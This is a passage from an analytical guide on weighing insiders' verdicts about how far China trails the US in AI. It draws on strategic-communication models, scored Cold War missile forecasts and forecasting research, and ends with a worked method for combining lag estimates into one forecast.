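Anthropic used a narrow lead to argue for the opposite policy. In May 2026, according to Axios, it called for stricter export controls and protection against Chinese theft of intellectual property, in order to strengthen American leadership. If the lead is only months long and depends on compute, selling compute to the follower could end it. Controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also had an interest in his calm verdict on DeepSeek, because the case for controlling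 chips would have been much weaker if DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach the frontier with very little compute.

To work out a speaker's slant, a forecaster needs to know which policy the speaker wants and how the speaker gets from the verdict to that policy. The verdict alone isn't enough, because people can use the same lag to argue for opposite policies. One speaker may cite a short lag to argue that controls have failed, and another to argue that they need tightening. A long lag, as with Soviet computers, can also support either side.

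Bessent's claim that the US was ahead served diplomacy by presenting the safety talks as a sign of strength, at a time when members of both parties in Congress were urging Trump's officials to be careful in Beijing. There is a real argument behind the claim, since a country in the lead can accept common rules without fearing that they will lock it into second place. But he would hardly have announced at a summit that the US was behind, so his statement is weak evidence of who leads. That same week, Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposed a global system of AI governance that might include China. He said that AI goes beyond ordinary trade issues, and his case did not rest on an American lead.

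Chinese companies can gain from playing their progress down or up. A company that wants more chips or help from the state gains by stressing how far behind it is and blaming a shortage of compute. One that fears American sanctions also gains by sounding modest, and the White House was considering trade blacklists after the Chinese releases of July 2026. But one that wants customers and investors gains by claiming to be level. DeepSeek's own estimate of V4 Pro's lag was longer than its published scores implied. That admission goes against its interest in winning customers, but it may also reassure officials in Washington. While American officials were arguing over how tightly to restrict Huawei, its chief executive likewise said that the US exaggerated the company's achievements.

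### Why a verdict against interest tells more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the truth and a listener who doesn't, but who knows the adviser's slant. Lying carries no direct penalty, and the listener can't check what the adviser says. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can credibly report only which of several ranges contains the truth, and that these reports can be more informative when the two people's interests are closer.

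*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which the truth θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener picks a figure a and wants it to match the truth, so the listener's loss is (a − θ)². Suppose the adviser wants the figure to be 0.1 above the truth, so the adviser's loss is (a − θ − 0.1)².

The listener can't trust exact reports. If the listener believed every number, an adviser who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would say 0.7, and so on.

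Now let the adviser say only "low" or "high", meaning below or above some cutoff c. The listener's best guess is the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". An adviser who sees a truth of exactly c must find the two messages equally good, because otherwise advisers who see a truth just to one side of c would send the wrong one. That adviser wants the figure c + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two guesses:

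c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2

This gives c = 0.3, so the credible messages are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the listener's estimate is 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants the listener's estimate to be 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser truthfully says "below 0.3".

A third message could not be credible here. The same condition at each cutoff makes every range wider than the one below it by four times the slant, or 0.4. Three ranges would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small w is. Three messages can be credible only if the slant is under 1/12, and two only if it is under 1/4.

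The message that goes against the adviser's interest is the more precise one. On a scale from 0 to 1, "low" places the truth in a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. Suppose that a lag could be anything from 0 to 20 months, and an official wants the public to think it is two months longer than it is. The credible messages are "under six months" and "over six months". If the official says "eleven months", a listener should conclude only that the lag is over six months, which leaves a 14-month range. If the official admits that the lag is under six months, the range is only six months.

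Bayes' rule gives a similar result for Chaillan and Iyer. Take a forecaster who thought it 50 percent likely that China led in military AI. Suppose that Chaillan would have sounded the alarm with a probability of 90 percent if China led and 70 percent if it did not, and that Iyer would have denied it with a probability of 80 percent if China led and 95 percent if it did not. If the two spoke independently, the alarm and the denial together give

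0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 52 percent.

Chaillan's claim and Iyer's denial together move the forecaster's estimate by two points. If Iyer had agreed with Chaillan instead, the 80 and 95 percent would become 20 and 5, and the estimate would be 84 percent. The numbers are invented, but a serving official's agreement would have been much stronger evidence than the denial was.

Testimony against interest is rarer than argument and deserves attention. In 1959 the Air Force accepted that the Soviets were testing their missile at a deliberate pace, which weakened its case for a crash program. Herbert Simon and the other scientists who dismissed the cybernetics scare gave up a chance at generous funding. Kessler told Congress that China was catching up quickly even as he defended the controls meant to prevent that.

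One limit of the model is that it assumes the listener knows which way the adviser leans and by how much. Wolitzky also notes that free talk can always fail completely, with the listener ignoring every message, and that this is the only possible outcome if the adviser wants the highest figure whatever the truth is. For example, a listener learns nothing about China from a lobbyist who would call it a mortal threat regardless of the evidence.

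The asymmetry can also reverse. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the adviser chooses what to investigate before giving advice, and investigating takes resources. An adviser biased toward high figures can then be more precise when recommending a high figure. So a forecaster should ask who chose what to investigate. An agency that has spent years looking for signs of Chinese strength may give very detailed warnings but only vague reassurance.

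A slanted adviser can often be trusted on comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to a buyer who will take one at most. The buyer's alternative to buying is equally likely to be worth anything in the same range. The seller profits equally from either sale, so has no reason to lie about which good is better. If the seller says which one it is, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, an official who always wants a bigger budget may still be honest about whether China is closer in models or in chips. This fails if the adviser wants the money to go to one of them in particular, as a chip maker probably would.

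### When opposed advocates bring out the truth

Many people hope that a quarrel between interested parties will expose the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied cases where listeners can verify the evidence, so an advocate can hide it but can't fake it. They found that a single interested party can be enough to expose the facts if the listener is well informed and suitably skeptical.

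Suppose an American company has tested a Chinese model and wants the American lead to look long. If its results show the longest lead anyone thinks possible, it publishes them. Listeners then know that silence means a shorter lead, so a company whose results show the second-longest lead also publishes, to keep listeners from assuming the lead is even shorter. The same reasoning applies to each shorter lead in turn, so a skeptical listener can work out the result whether or not the company publishes. This fails if listeners don't know that the company has results, or what it wants them to believe.

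Hearing from advocates on opposing sides can make up for a listener's lesser expertise. This requires that, whatever the truth is, someone who has the evidence wants it known (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011, *Competition in Persuasion*). The case of DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to this. DeepSeek published flattering test results, and because anyone could download the model, American officials could run their own tests and publish less flattering results. A forecaster who read both sets of results knew more than either side would have volunteered.

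Chaillan and Iyer did not meet the condition, because neither could show the public the classified evidence. Their exchange turned to accusations about cloud contracts. The armed services of 1961 were strongly opposed to one another, but they had no decisive evidence to reveal until satellites photographed the missile sites.

Competition can even reduce how much information companies disclose. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each patient. Each drug works well for one patient in five. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work well for them. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. But a company that reveals alone falls to 20 percent while its rival rises to 40, so both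 stay silent. If each could reveal results for the other's drug, all the results would be disclosed. AI companies are in a similar position with their unreleased models, since each can disclose information only about its own models, and a rival might profit from what it learns.

Other models differ on whether a listener should want opposed experts. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe work by Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that when evidence takes effort to gather, two advocates with opposed interests serve a decision maker better than one neutral investigator. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that a decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with several, even when an expert with the opposite bias is available. Experts in both models have to work to get their evidence, so a panel with one hawk and one dove is not necessarily balanced. A forecaster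 should find out what each of them investigated.

Most public testimony is partly verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places talk with no penalty for lying at one end of a continuum and verifiable evidence at the other, with the penalty rising as lies become easier to expose. Huang's account of Nvidia's shipments is near the verifiable end and his "nanoseconds" remark is near the other, so a forecaster should discount the remark more for motive.

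### How discounting for motive goes wrong

A source with a stake in the answer may still be right. In June 1961 the Army and Navy came closest to the true number of Soviet launchers. A forecaster who ignored all three services because of their stake would have been left with the CIA director's and the State Department's figures, which were at least 12 times too high. The Army and Navy argued that such huge missiles would have been hard to hide, and that argument would have been just as good from someone with no budget at stake. A motive can reduce the weight of a verdict given without reasons to zero, but it can't make the verdict evidence for the opposite, and it has no bearing on reasons that a forecaster can check.

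A sincere verdict can still be biased, because people often get their posts by holding certain beliefs. A president who wants less regulation will probably appoint an adviser who already thinks the race is close and rules are dangerous. When the adviser later says so honestly, listeners learn what the president was looking for but little about the race, because they would probably have heard the same verdict whether or not it was true.

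People also choose jobs that fit views they already hold. Chaillan told Nextgov that after the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks he wanted to do more than build "another stupid mobile application", and he joined the Department of Homeland Security months later. Someone who changes careers for that reason already takes threats seriously, and Chaillan, who had been starting software companies since he was 15, was likely to see software as the answer.

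What an insider learned after getting access is more informative than what they believed on arrival. Chaillan claimed to have learned something, telling The Washington Times that China was catching up "slowly but surely" even where the US used to lead. That is better evidence that the gap was narrowing than that China was already ahead, as he also claimed. An insider's view is even more informative when it has moved away from the one that got them the job.

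Forecasters can also easily discount only the people they disagree with. Chaillan attributed Iyer's decisions to ego, and strangers online accused Chaillan of having been led by China. Nearly everyone who commented in October 2021 had something to promote, so a forecaster who dismissed witnesses for having a motive could have dismissed almost all of them, or only the inconvenient ones. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist who was less pessimistic than Chaillan, wanted more government money for open development. An executive at a quantum-computing company told Verdict that it was too early to name a winner because quantum computers would change what AI means. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had warned that China could take the lead within a decade, had published a 752-page report that proposed spending billions to prevent this.

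As a safeguard, a forecaster can write down, before hearing the verdict, which answer would help the speaker and with which audience, and decide then how much to discount the verdict. In September 2025 a forecaster could have noted that Huang would gain with officials if Chinese chips looked strong, since that weakened the case for a ban, and with Nvidia's shareholders if the chips looked weak. Export policy was probably the stronger motive, because he was arguing about it at the time, but his incentive to please shareholders is a reason to discount his verdict less. If the opposing motives look equally strong, as they often do for the head of a Chinese company, the forecaster can't tell which way the speaker leans and so can't treat either answer as an admission against interest.

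## Check how well insiders have judged

A forecaster who discounts an insider's claim because of the insider's motives has to guess how much those motives bias it. The forecaster can measure the bias from the insider's past forecasts instead, provided they gave a number and a date and the outcome later became known. Few public statements about AI meet that standard yet. The forecasts of the American agencies that argued over Soviet missiles did, so they can be scored.

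### Scoring the forecasts of June 1961

US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers operational on October 1, 1963, plus about 15 at the test range, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Take 110 as the outcome, and the middle of each agency's June 1961 range for mid-1963 as its forecast. Then calculate

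log error = ln(forecast / outcome).

A forecast of 110 scores 0. One that is twice too high scores 0.69, and one that is half the true number scores −0.69.

| Agency | Forecast for mid-1963 | Midpoint | Times too high | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 100–200 | 150 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| CIA director | 150–300 | 225 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| State Department | 200–450 | 325 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Air Force | 550 | 550 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

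A ratio measures error better than subtraction here. Subtraction favors anyone who guesses low when unsure. An agency that forecast no missiles would have been off by only 110 launchers, while the Air Force was off by 440. An error of 50 launchers also matters far more when the true number is 110 than when it is 1,500.

The forecasts were for mid-1963, three months before the count. Later analysts put the mid-1963 force at 91, and scoring against that figure adds 0.2 to every error without changing the order. The order isn't very informative, because all four midpoints were too high, so ranking them from best to worst is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest.

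The Army and Navy also relied on the CIA's forecast more than the table suggests. In the CIA text, the two services expected 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1962, 100 to 200 in mid-1963 and 150 to 300 in mid-1964. Those are the CIA director's figures for 1961, 1962 and 1963, each moved one year later. The services accepted the CIA's reasoning about how fast the Soviets would build launchers but disagreed about how many the Soviets already had. The CIA's pace of 50 to 100 launchers a year was about right. The Soviets had four in mid-1961, and in October 1963 the agencies expected 205 to 235 by mid-1964, including 20 to 25 at the test range. Without the test-range launchers, that implies about 65 a year. So the CIA director's error came almost entirely from overestimating how many launchers the Soviets had in 1961.

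The low forecasters were also lucky. The Soviets interrupted deployment in the summer and fall of 1962, probably for technical reasons, which left them with a somewhat smaller force than the agencies had expected. The Army and Navy came close on the number of launchers, but they had thought the Soviets might be about to deploy their existing, cumbersome missile, and nearly all the launchers that followed were for its successor.

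The same score can follow each agency through four successive forecasts for mid-1963:

| Forecast made | CIA director | State | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| August 1960 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| June 1961 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| September 1961 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

In June 1961 the CIA director's and the Army's forecasts were 0.4 apart. By September, after better satellite photographs arrived, the CIA director's forecast had moved by 0.8, so the new evidence mattered about twice as much as the difference in judgment between the two agencies. The same photographs had less effect on the Air Force, which still forecast more than twice the true number.

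One outcome can't establish that the Army and Navy were better judges. Suppose one agency comes closer to the truth than another on 60 percent of questions. Its chance of being ahead is 60 percent after one question, about 75 percent after 11 independent questions, and about 98 percent after 100. The four rows above are far from independent, since they all concern one force on one date.

### The same agencies in later years

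The lowest estimate is not always the safest, even though the 1961 case might suggest it. In October 1963 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1969. By late 1969 the Soviets had more than 1,000, which gives a log error of about −0.6 at the midpoint. The Air Force, which had forecast 1,150 for mid-1965, might have claimed that it was right but early. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, call this the "off-on-timing defense". A forecaster should rarely accept it, because almost any prediction of growth comes true if its date is ignored.

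By the 1970s, critics were accusing US intelligence agencies of underrating the Soviets. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts work from the same secret evidence as the agencies' own analysts. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B. Its organizers chose members already known to take a grim view of Soviet intentions, so readers could have predicted most of its grim conclusions from the list of members.

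Team B's report did contain a checkable forecast, that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. That is a log error of 0.8, about as large as the CIA director's in June 1961. The panel also reasoned about missing evidence as the Air Force had. It found no sign that the Soviets had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway.

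In 1989 the CIA reviewed the joint forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces from 1974 to 1986 and found that they consistently overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize. The overestimates began before 1976, so Team B had pushed the agencies further in the wrong direction. The critics' complaint that the agencies underestimated the Soviets was fair about the forecasts of the 1960s but out of date by the time they made it.

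Tetlock and Mellers describe how overseers can produce swings like these. After a public failure, they write, the easiest lesson for an agency is "Whatever you do next time, don't make the last mistake." Analysts who have missed a threat start raising the alarm on weaker evidence, so they miss fewer threats and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones. The missile forecasts fit this pattern. They were too high in 1961, too low in 1963 and too high again from 1974. But Soviet leaders changed their plans several times in those years, so blame may not explain every swing. A forecaster weighing an official's verdict on AI can still ask which mistake the official's agency was last blamed for.

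### Larger studies of experts and analysts

Three decades of missile estimates still amount to a handful of outcomes. Philip Tetlock collected far more for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events, and gathered tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly better in their own fields than well-read outsiders. The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst.

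Intelligence analysts did much better when researchers scored them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports with what happened. The reports came from two teams in a Canadian government office that covers the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014). In an example one of the researchers gave in Policy Options, an analyst judged it "very unlikely", recorded as a 1 in 10 chance, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

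Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were very good at both calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster can have the first without the second. Take 100 possible events, of which 10 happen. Ann says 10 percent for every one. Ben says 50 percent for 20 events, including the 10 that happen, and 0 for the other 80. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben has narrowed the search. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

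- Ann: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Ben: 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.05

Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Among the Canadians, senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the Canadian results contradict Tetlock's. His experts did worst on forecasts that often reached five years or more ahead, when they held strong theories and did not feel answerable for their judgments. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59 percent looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year, and the analysts were risking their reputations and jobs. The questions may also have been easy, as forecasting the weather is easier in Phoenix, where it varies little, than in St. Louis, to use Tetlock and Mellers's comparison. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts rated 55 percent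 of the questions as "harder", but only after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?"

Some questions about national AI standing are much easier to answer than others. American companies have led Epoch AI's index since 2023, so an insider who has always correctly predicted that an American model would lead the next month has shown almost no skill. Predicting how far behind China will be is harder, since the lag on that index has ranged from four months to 14, with an average of seven. Even so, somebody who always said "seven months" would never have been wrong by more than a factor of two. A forecaster can use that answer as a baseline and give special weight only to insiders whose dated estimates have been more accurate.

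Few official insiders could produce such figures. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so cannot know their own biases. The Canadian program they review, which ran for about a decade, is an exception. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted their rules of good practice on the word of respected insiders, that most of the rules were never tested, and that some may make analysis worse. An official's confidence in an agency's methods is therefore weak evidence that the methods work.

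### Volunteers against analysts with secrets

The best-known challenge to insiders came from a forecasting contest funded by the US intelligence agencies' own research arm. Participants did not need access to secrets to do well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on two years of the contest, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. The same people tended to do well throughout, so the differences between them were not mostly luck. The better forecasters scored higher on reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Training in probability also helped, as did working in teams that shared information and debated their reasoning.

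Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the contest. They cite a *Washington Post* columnist who wrote that the methods developed in the contest, which cost $5 million a year, were reportedly more accurate than the intelligence agencies, whose budget was well over $5 billion. People later repeated this as the claim that top amateur forecasters, or superforecasters, beat analysts with classified information by about 30 percent.

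The claim goes back partly to Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the project's forecasts with prices on a market where intelligence analysts with security clearances bet on the same kind of question. The project's best method beat the analysts' market. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), objected that the two groups' forecasts had also been combined in different ways. The project used a formula that gave more weight to better forecasters, while the analysts' forecasts came from a market with apparently little trading. When the volunteers also traded on a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

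On that reading, the volunteers matched the analysts without access to secret information, and the formula produced the rest of the lead. The result is still a reason not to defer to people just because they have a security clearance. But the market may understate how well analysts can forecast, because betting on it was a sideline to their main work. Other researchers tried to score the agencies' written reports by asking readers what probabilities the reports implied. The readers' answers stayed close to their own opinions, so the scores probably didn't measure the reports. After reading the reports, though, the readers made their own forecasts, which were slightly more accurate than the analysts' market. This suggests that the reports contained something useful.

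The same problem arises with AI insiders who use phrases such as "a lot". If two listeners each turn that phrase into a number and score it, their scores will mostly reflect how they interpreted the phrase.

### What panels of AI experts have forecast

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a standing panel for forecasts about AI with specific dates. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers an early round, held in August and September 2025, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff of policy institutes. Later rounds have dealt with robotics, jobs, security and geopolitics, and AI research.

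The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Many forecasters thought this nearly impossible by 2027 or 2030. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported that month. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The 60 percent forecast for 2040 gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while a 2 percent forecast for 2027 would get 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

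The panel also forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November METR found that the length of task AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent figure has kept the same pace, it will reach

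3.1 × 2^(7.8/3.6) ≈ 14 hours

by the end of December, about four times the median forecast. The median expert had not expected eight hours until 2030.

An older contest supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers to humanity. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

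These results give some support to the heads of AI laboratories, whose warnings of imminent superintelligence, as Murphy and colleagues noted, went far beyond what most of the panel expected. The laboratories could see unreleased models, which probably helped them predict the next year's results. But superintelligence has not arrived, so that part of their forecast can't be scored yet. Errors about the speed of progress also don't carry over to forecasts of how countries rank in AI. If American and Chinese models both improve twice as fast as expected, a forecast of either country's progress will be badly wrong. But a forecast that one country will match the other's April model by October may be too cautious if the follower sped up, or exactly right if only the leader did.

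A panel's figures need the same scrutiny as an official's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew a complaint that it reported some answers as probabilities, when panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. A panelist who is sure that 30 percent will choose "rapid progress" answers 30, even if they think it has no chance of being the majority's verdict. The institute agreed to correct how it described the results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of human forecasting by 2028. Many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little because the questions favored machines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in that reading, but it is quoting the forecasters' own reasons.

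Whether a forecast counts as right can also depend on how the question is worded. The median expert surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not settle the question because the models were already public, so a forecaster who had anticipated the order would get no credit yet.

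Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each account for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. If variation is measured as variance, the whole panel's spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's. A forecaster who adopts one expert's range should therefore widen it by about 40%.

Few of these questions concern who leads. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks how large the American lead will be on several benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The question deserves more weight than the answers, because it has a date, a unit and a scheduled resolution in June 2027, but only 11 people had answered it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a 2026 survey about how concentrated the most advanced AI will be in 2035. More than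 65 percent of respondents thought that a major open release of a frontier model would spread the capability more widely, but nobody can score that view for years.

In January 2026, Matt Sheehan estimated that a Chinese company would need 6 to 18 months to match the best new American model. His is one of the few public judgments from that month that a forecaster can already check. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a December model, on Epoch AI's index. By late October, when Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model had certainly passed everything the Americans had released by January. So matching took between about four and ten months, which is near the short end of Sheehan's range or just below it. Justin Lin's 20 percent can't be checked until 2029 at the earliest, and Nicolas Chaillan's forecast can't be checked until later still.

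### Access, forecasting skill and skill on one kind of question

People treat insiders as better judges for three reasons that the record allows a forecaster to separate.

Access to secret evidence helps most when the answer already exists and someone is hiding it. In 1961, careful reasoning from newspapers could not have replaced a photograph of a launch site, and three of the four forecasts became accurate within months of the photographs. Access helped much less in the forecasting contest, where many questions depended on decisions that governments had not yet made. An official's report on how many chips Huawei made last year could therefore deserve a lot of weight, even if the same official's view of Chinese AI in 2035 deserves little more than an informed stranger's.

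General forecasting skill shows up over many questions, and a job title isn't evidence of it. The contest's best participants earned their reputations through hundreds of scored forecasts. Almost no AI executive or intelligence chief has a public record like that, so a forecaster can't assume either that they have the skill or that they lack it.

Insiders can be good at one kind of question and worse at a closely related one. British analysts beat the Americans on Soviet ICBMs but not on shorter-range missiles, and Team B's members were far better at Soviet history than at predicting bomber production. The head of a laboratory who has correctly predicted the dates of three model releases has earned trust on the fourth. That record is a much weaker reason to trust them on when a Chinese rival will catch up, because the answer depends on the rival's chips and methods and on what Washington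 decides to sell. On that question, a forecaster should start from the measured average of seven months and ask what the executive knows about China that would justify a different estimate.

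## Combine conflicting reports into a forecast

After these checks, a forecaster usually still has several reports that disagree, and needs one estimate with an honest range. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a question that a named public source will settle on a named date.
2. Answer it from public measurements alone, with a range.
3. Convert each insider's report to the same quantity and date, correct its known biases, and give it a range too.
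4. Weight each estimate by its precision.
5. Count overlapping reports as fewer witnesses than they seem to be.
6. Add the uncertainty that no report can remove.

The forecaster looks at the public measurement before the testimony because anyone can check how the measurement was made. A forecaster who hears "six months" from a former national security adviser first will also tend to read the data as confirming it.

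### The question and the baseline

How many months before June 1, 2027 did an American model on public sale first reach the best score of any Chinese model on public sale that day? Scores are from version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. If no American model has reached that score, the answer is zero.

The question names the version because a new version can change the result. On October 23, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the company's better-known Intelligence Index, 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Willison reported. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a version with different tests, on which Kimi scored 46 and Astra 57, although neither model had changed. The same day, the company launched the Progress Index to follow models over time on one continuous scale.

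Raschka used that index to measure how far open-weight models lagged on the day their parameters came out. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The question counts from first sale, which shortens the lags for the two Kimi models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and posted the parameters eleven days later. Counting from the release date reduces K3's lag to 84 days. The same adjustment reduces K3.1 Pro's to 52.

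These are lags on release day, and the question asks about a date that may fall anywhere between releases. Moonshot's two releases were 99 days apart. If a stronger Chinese model appears at about that interval, the best one will on average have been on sale for about 50 days. The typical lag is then

(84 + 52) / 2 + 50 = 118 days, or 3.9 months.

Epoch AI provides a rough check from a different index, on which the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The seven-month average for Chinese models covers every year since 2023, including periods when the lag was much longer.

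The estimate of 3.9 months could be too high, because it ignores closed Chinese models and assumes that no other Chinese company passes Moonshot between its releases. It could be too low if American companies speed up. A standard deviation of one month seems reasonable for these doubts. (The standard deviation measures spread. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the estimate and 80 percent within 1.28.)

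Even someone who knew the typical lag exactly could not say what it will be on June 1. The date may fall just before a release or just after one, which adds a standard deviation of 0.9 months. Individual models do better or worse than usual, which adds 1.3 if the three lags above are a guide. Changes in policy or pace over six months might add another 1.2, which is a guess. Together they give

√(0.9² + 1.3² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.0 months.

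Including the uncertainty about the typical lag, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 months. The public data alone give a forecast of 3.9 months, with an 80 percent range from 1.0 to 6.8.

### Convert the reports

Many well-known verdicts can't be used here. Huang's "nanoseconds" was about chipmaking, and Trump gave no number when he said "by a lot". At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American competitiveness, agreed that the US was ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". A forecaster can't convert that phrase into months, or the gap of "around 3 percent" reported in China Daily.

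UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on hacking, which is a different ability. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months is about general ability, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives that model's lag on the Intelligence Index as 2.2 months. When the index's publisher has scored the model a report is about, the forecaster should use that score instead of the report.

Four reports remain. In January 2026, Hassabis put the American lead at six months. In June, David Sacks put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was "somewhere in the order of six months or so" (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Also in October, Zhang Yaqin said two to three months.

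None of the first three said which tests he had in mind, and the choice matters. *How far behind are open models* found gaps of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The Progress Index has so far shown short lags, as the public tests do. The forecaster should therefore multiply a figure based on private tests by about 5/9 and leave a figure based on tests like the index's unchanged. If the two are equally likely, the forecaster should multiply by 7/9, the average of 5/9 and 1, which turns Sullivan's six months into 4.7.

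Zhang's figure of "two to three months" needs a different correction. It matches the lags of the two Kimi models on release day, which were 1.7 and 2.8 months. But if Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in early October, it was more than five months behind on the index by then. If the figure is read as a release-day lag, it needs another 1.6 months to account for the average time since release.

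Each report also needs a spread. Five published estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from about two months to eight, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. A speaker who doesn't name the tests can hardly be more precise than that.

| Report | As given | Correction | On the index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 6 months | × 7/9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Sacks, June 2026 | 6–9 months | × 7/9 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
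| Sullivan, October 2026 | 6 months | × 7/9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Zhang, October 2026 | 2–3 months | + 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

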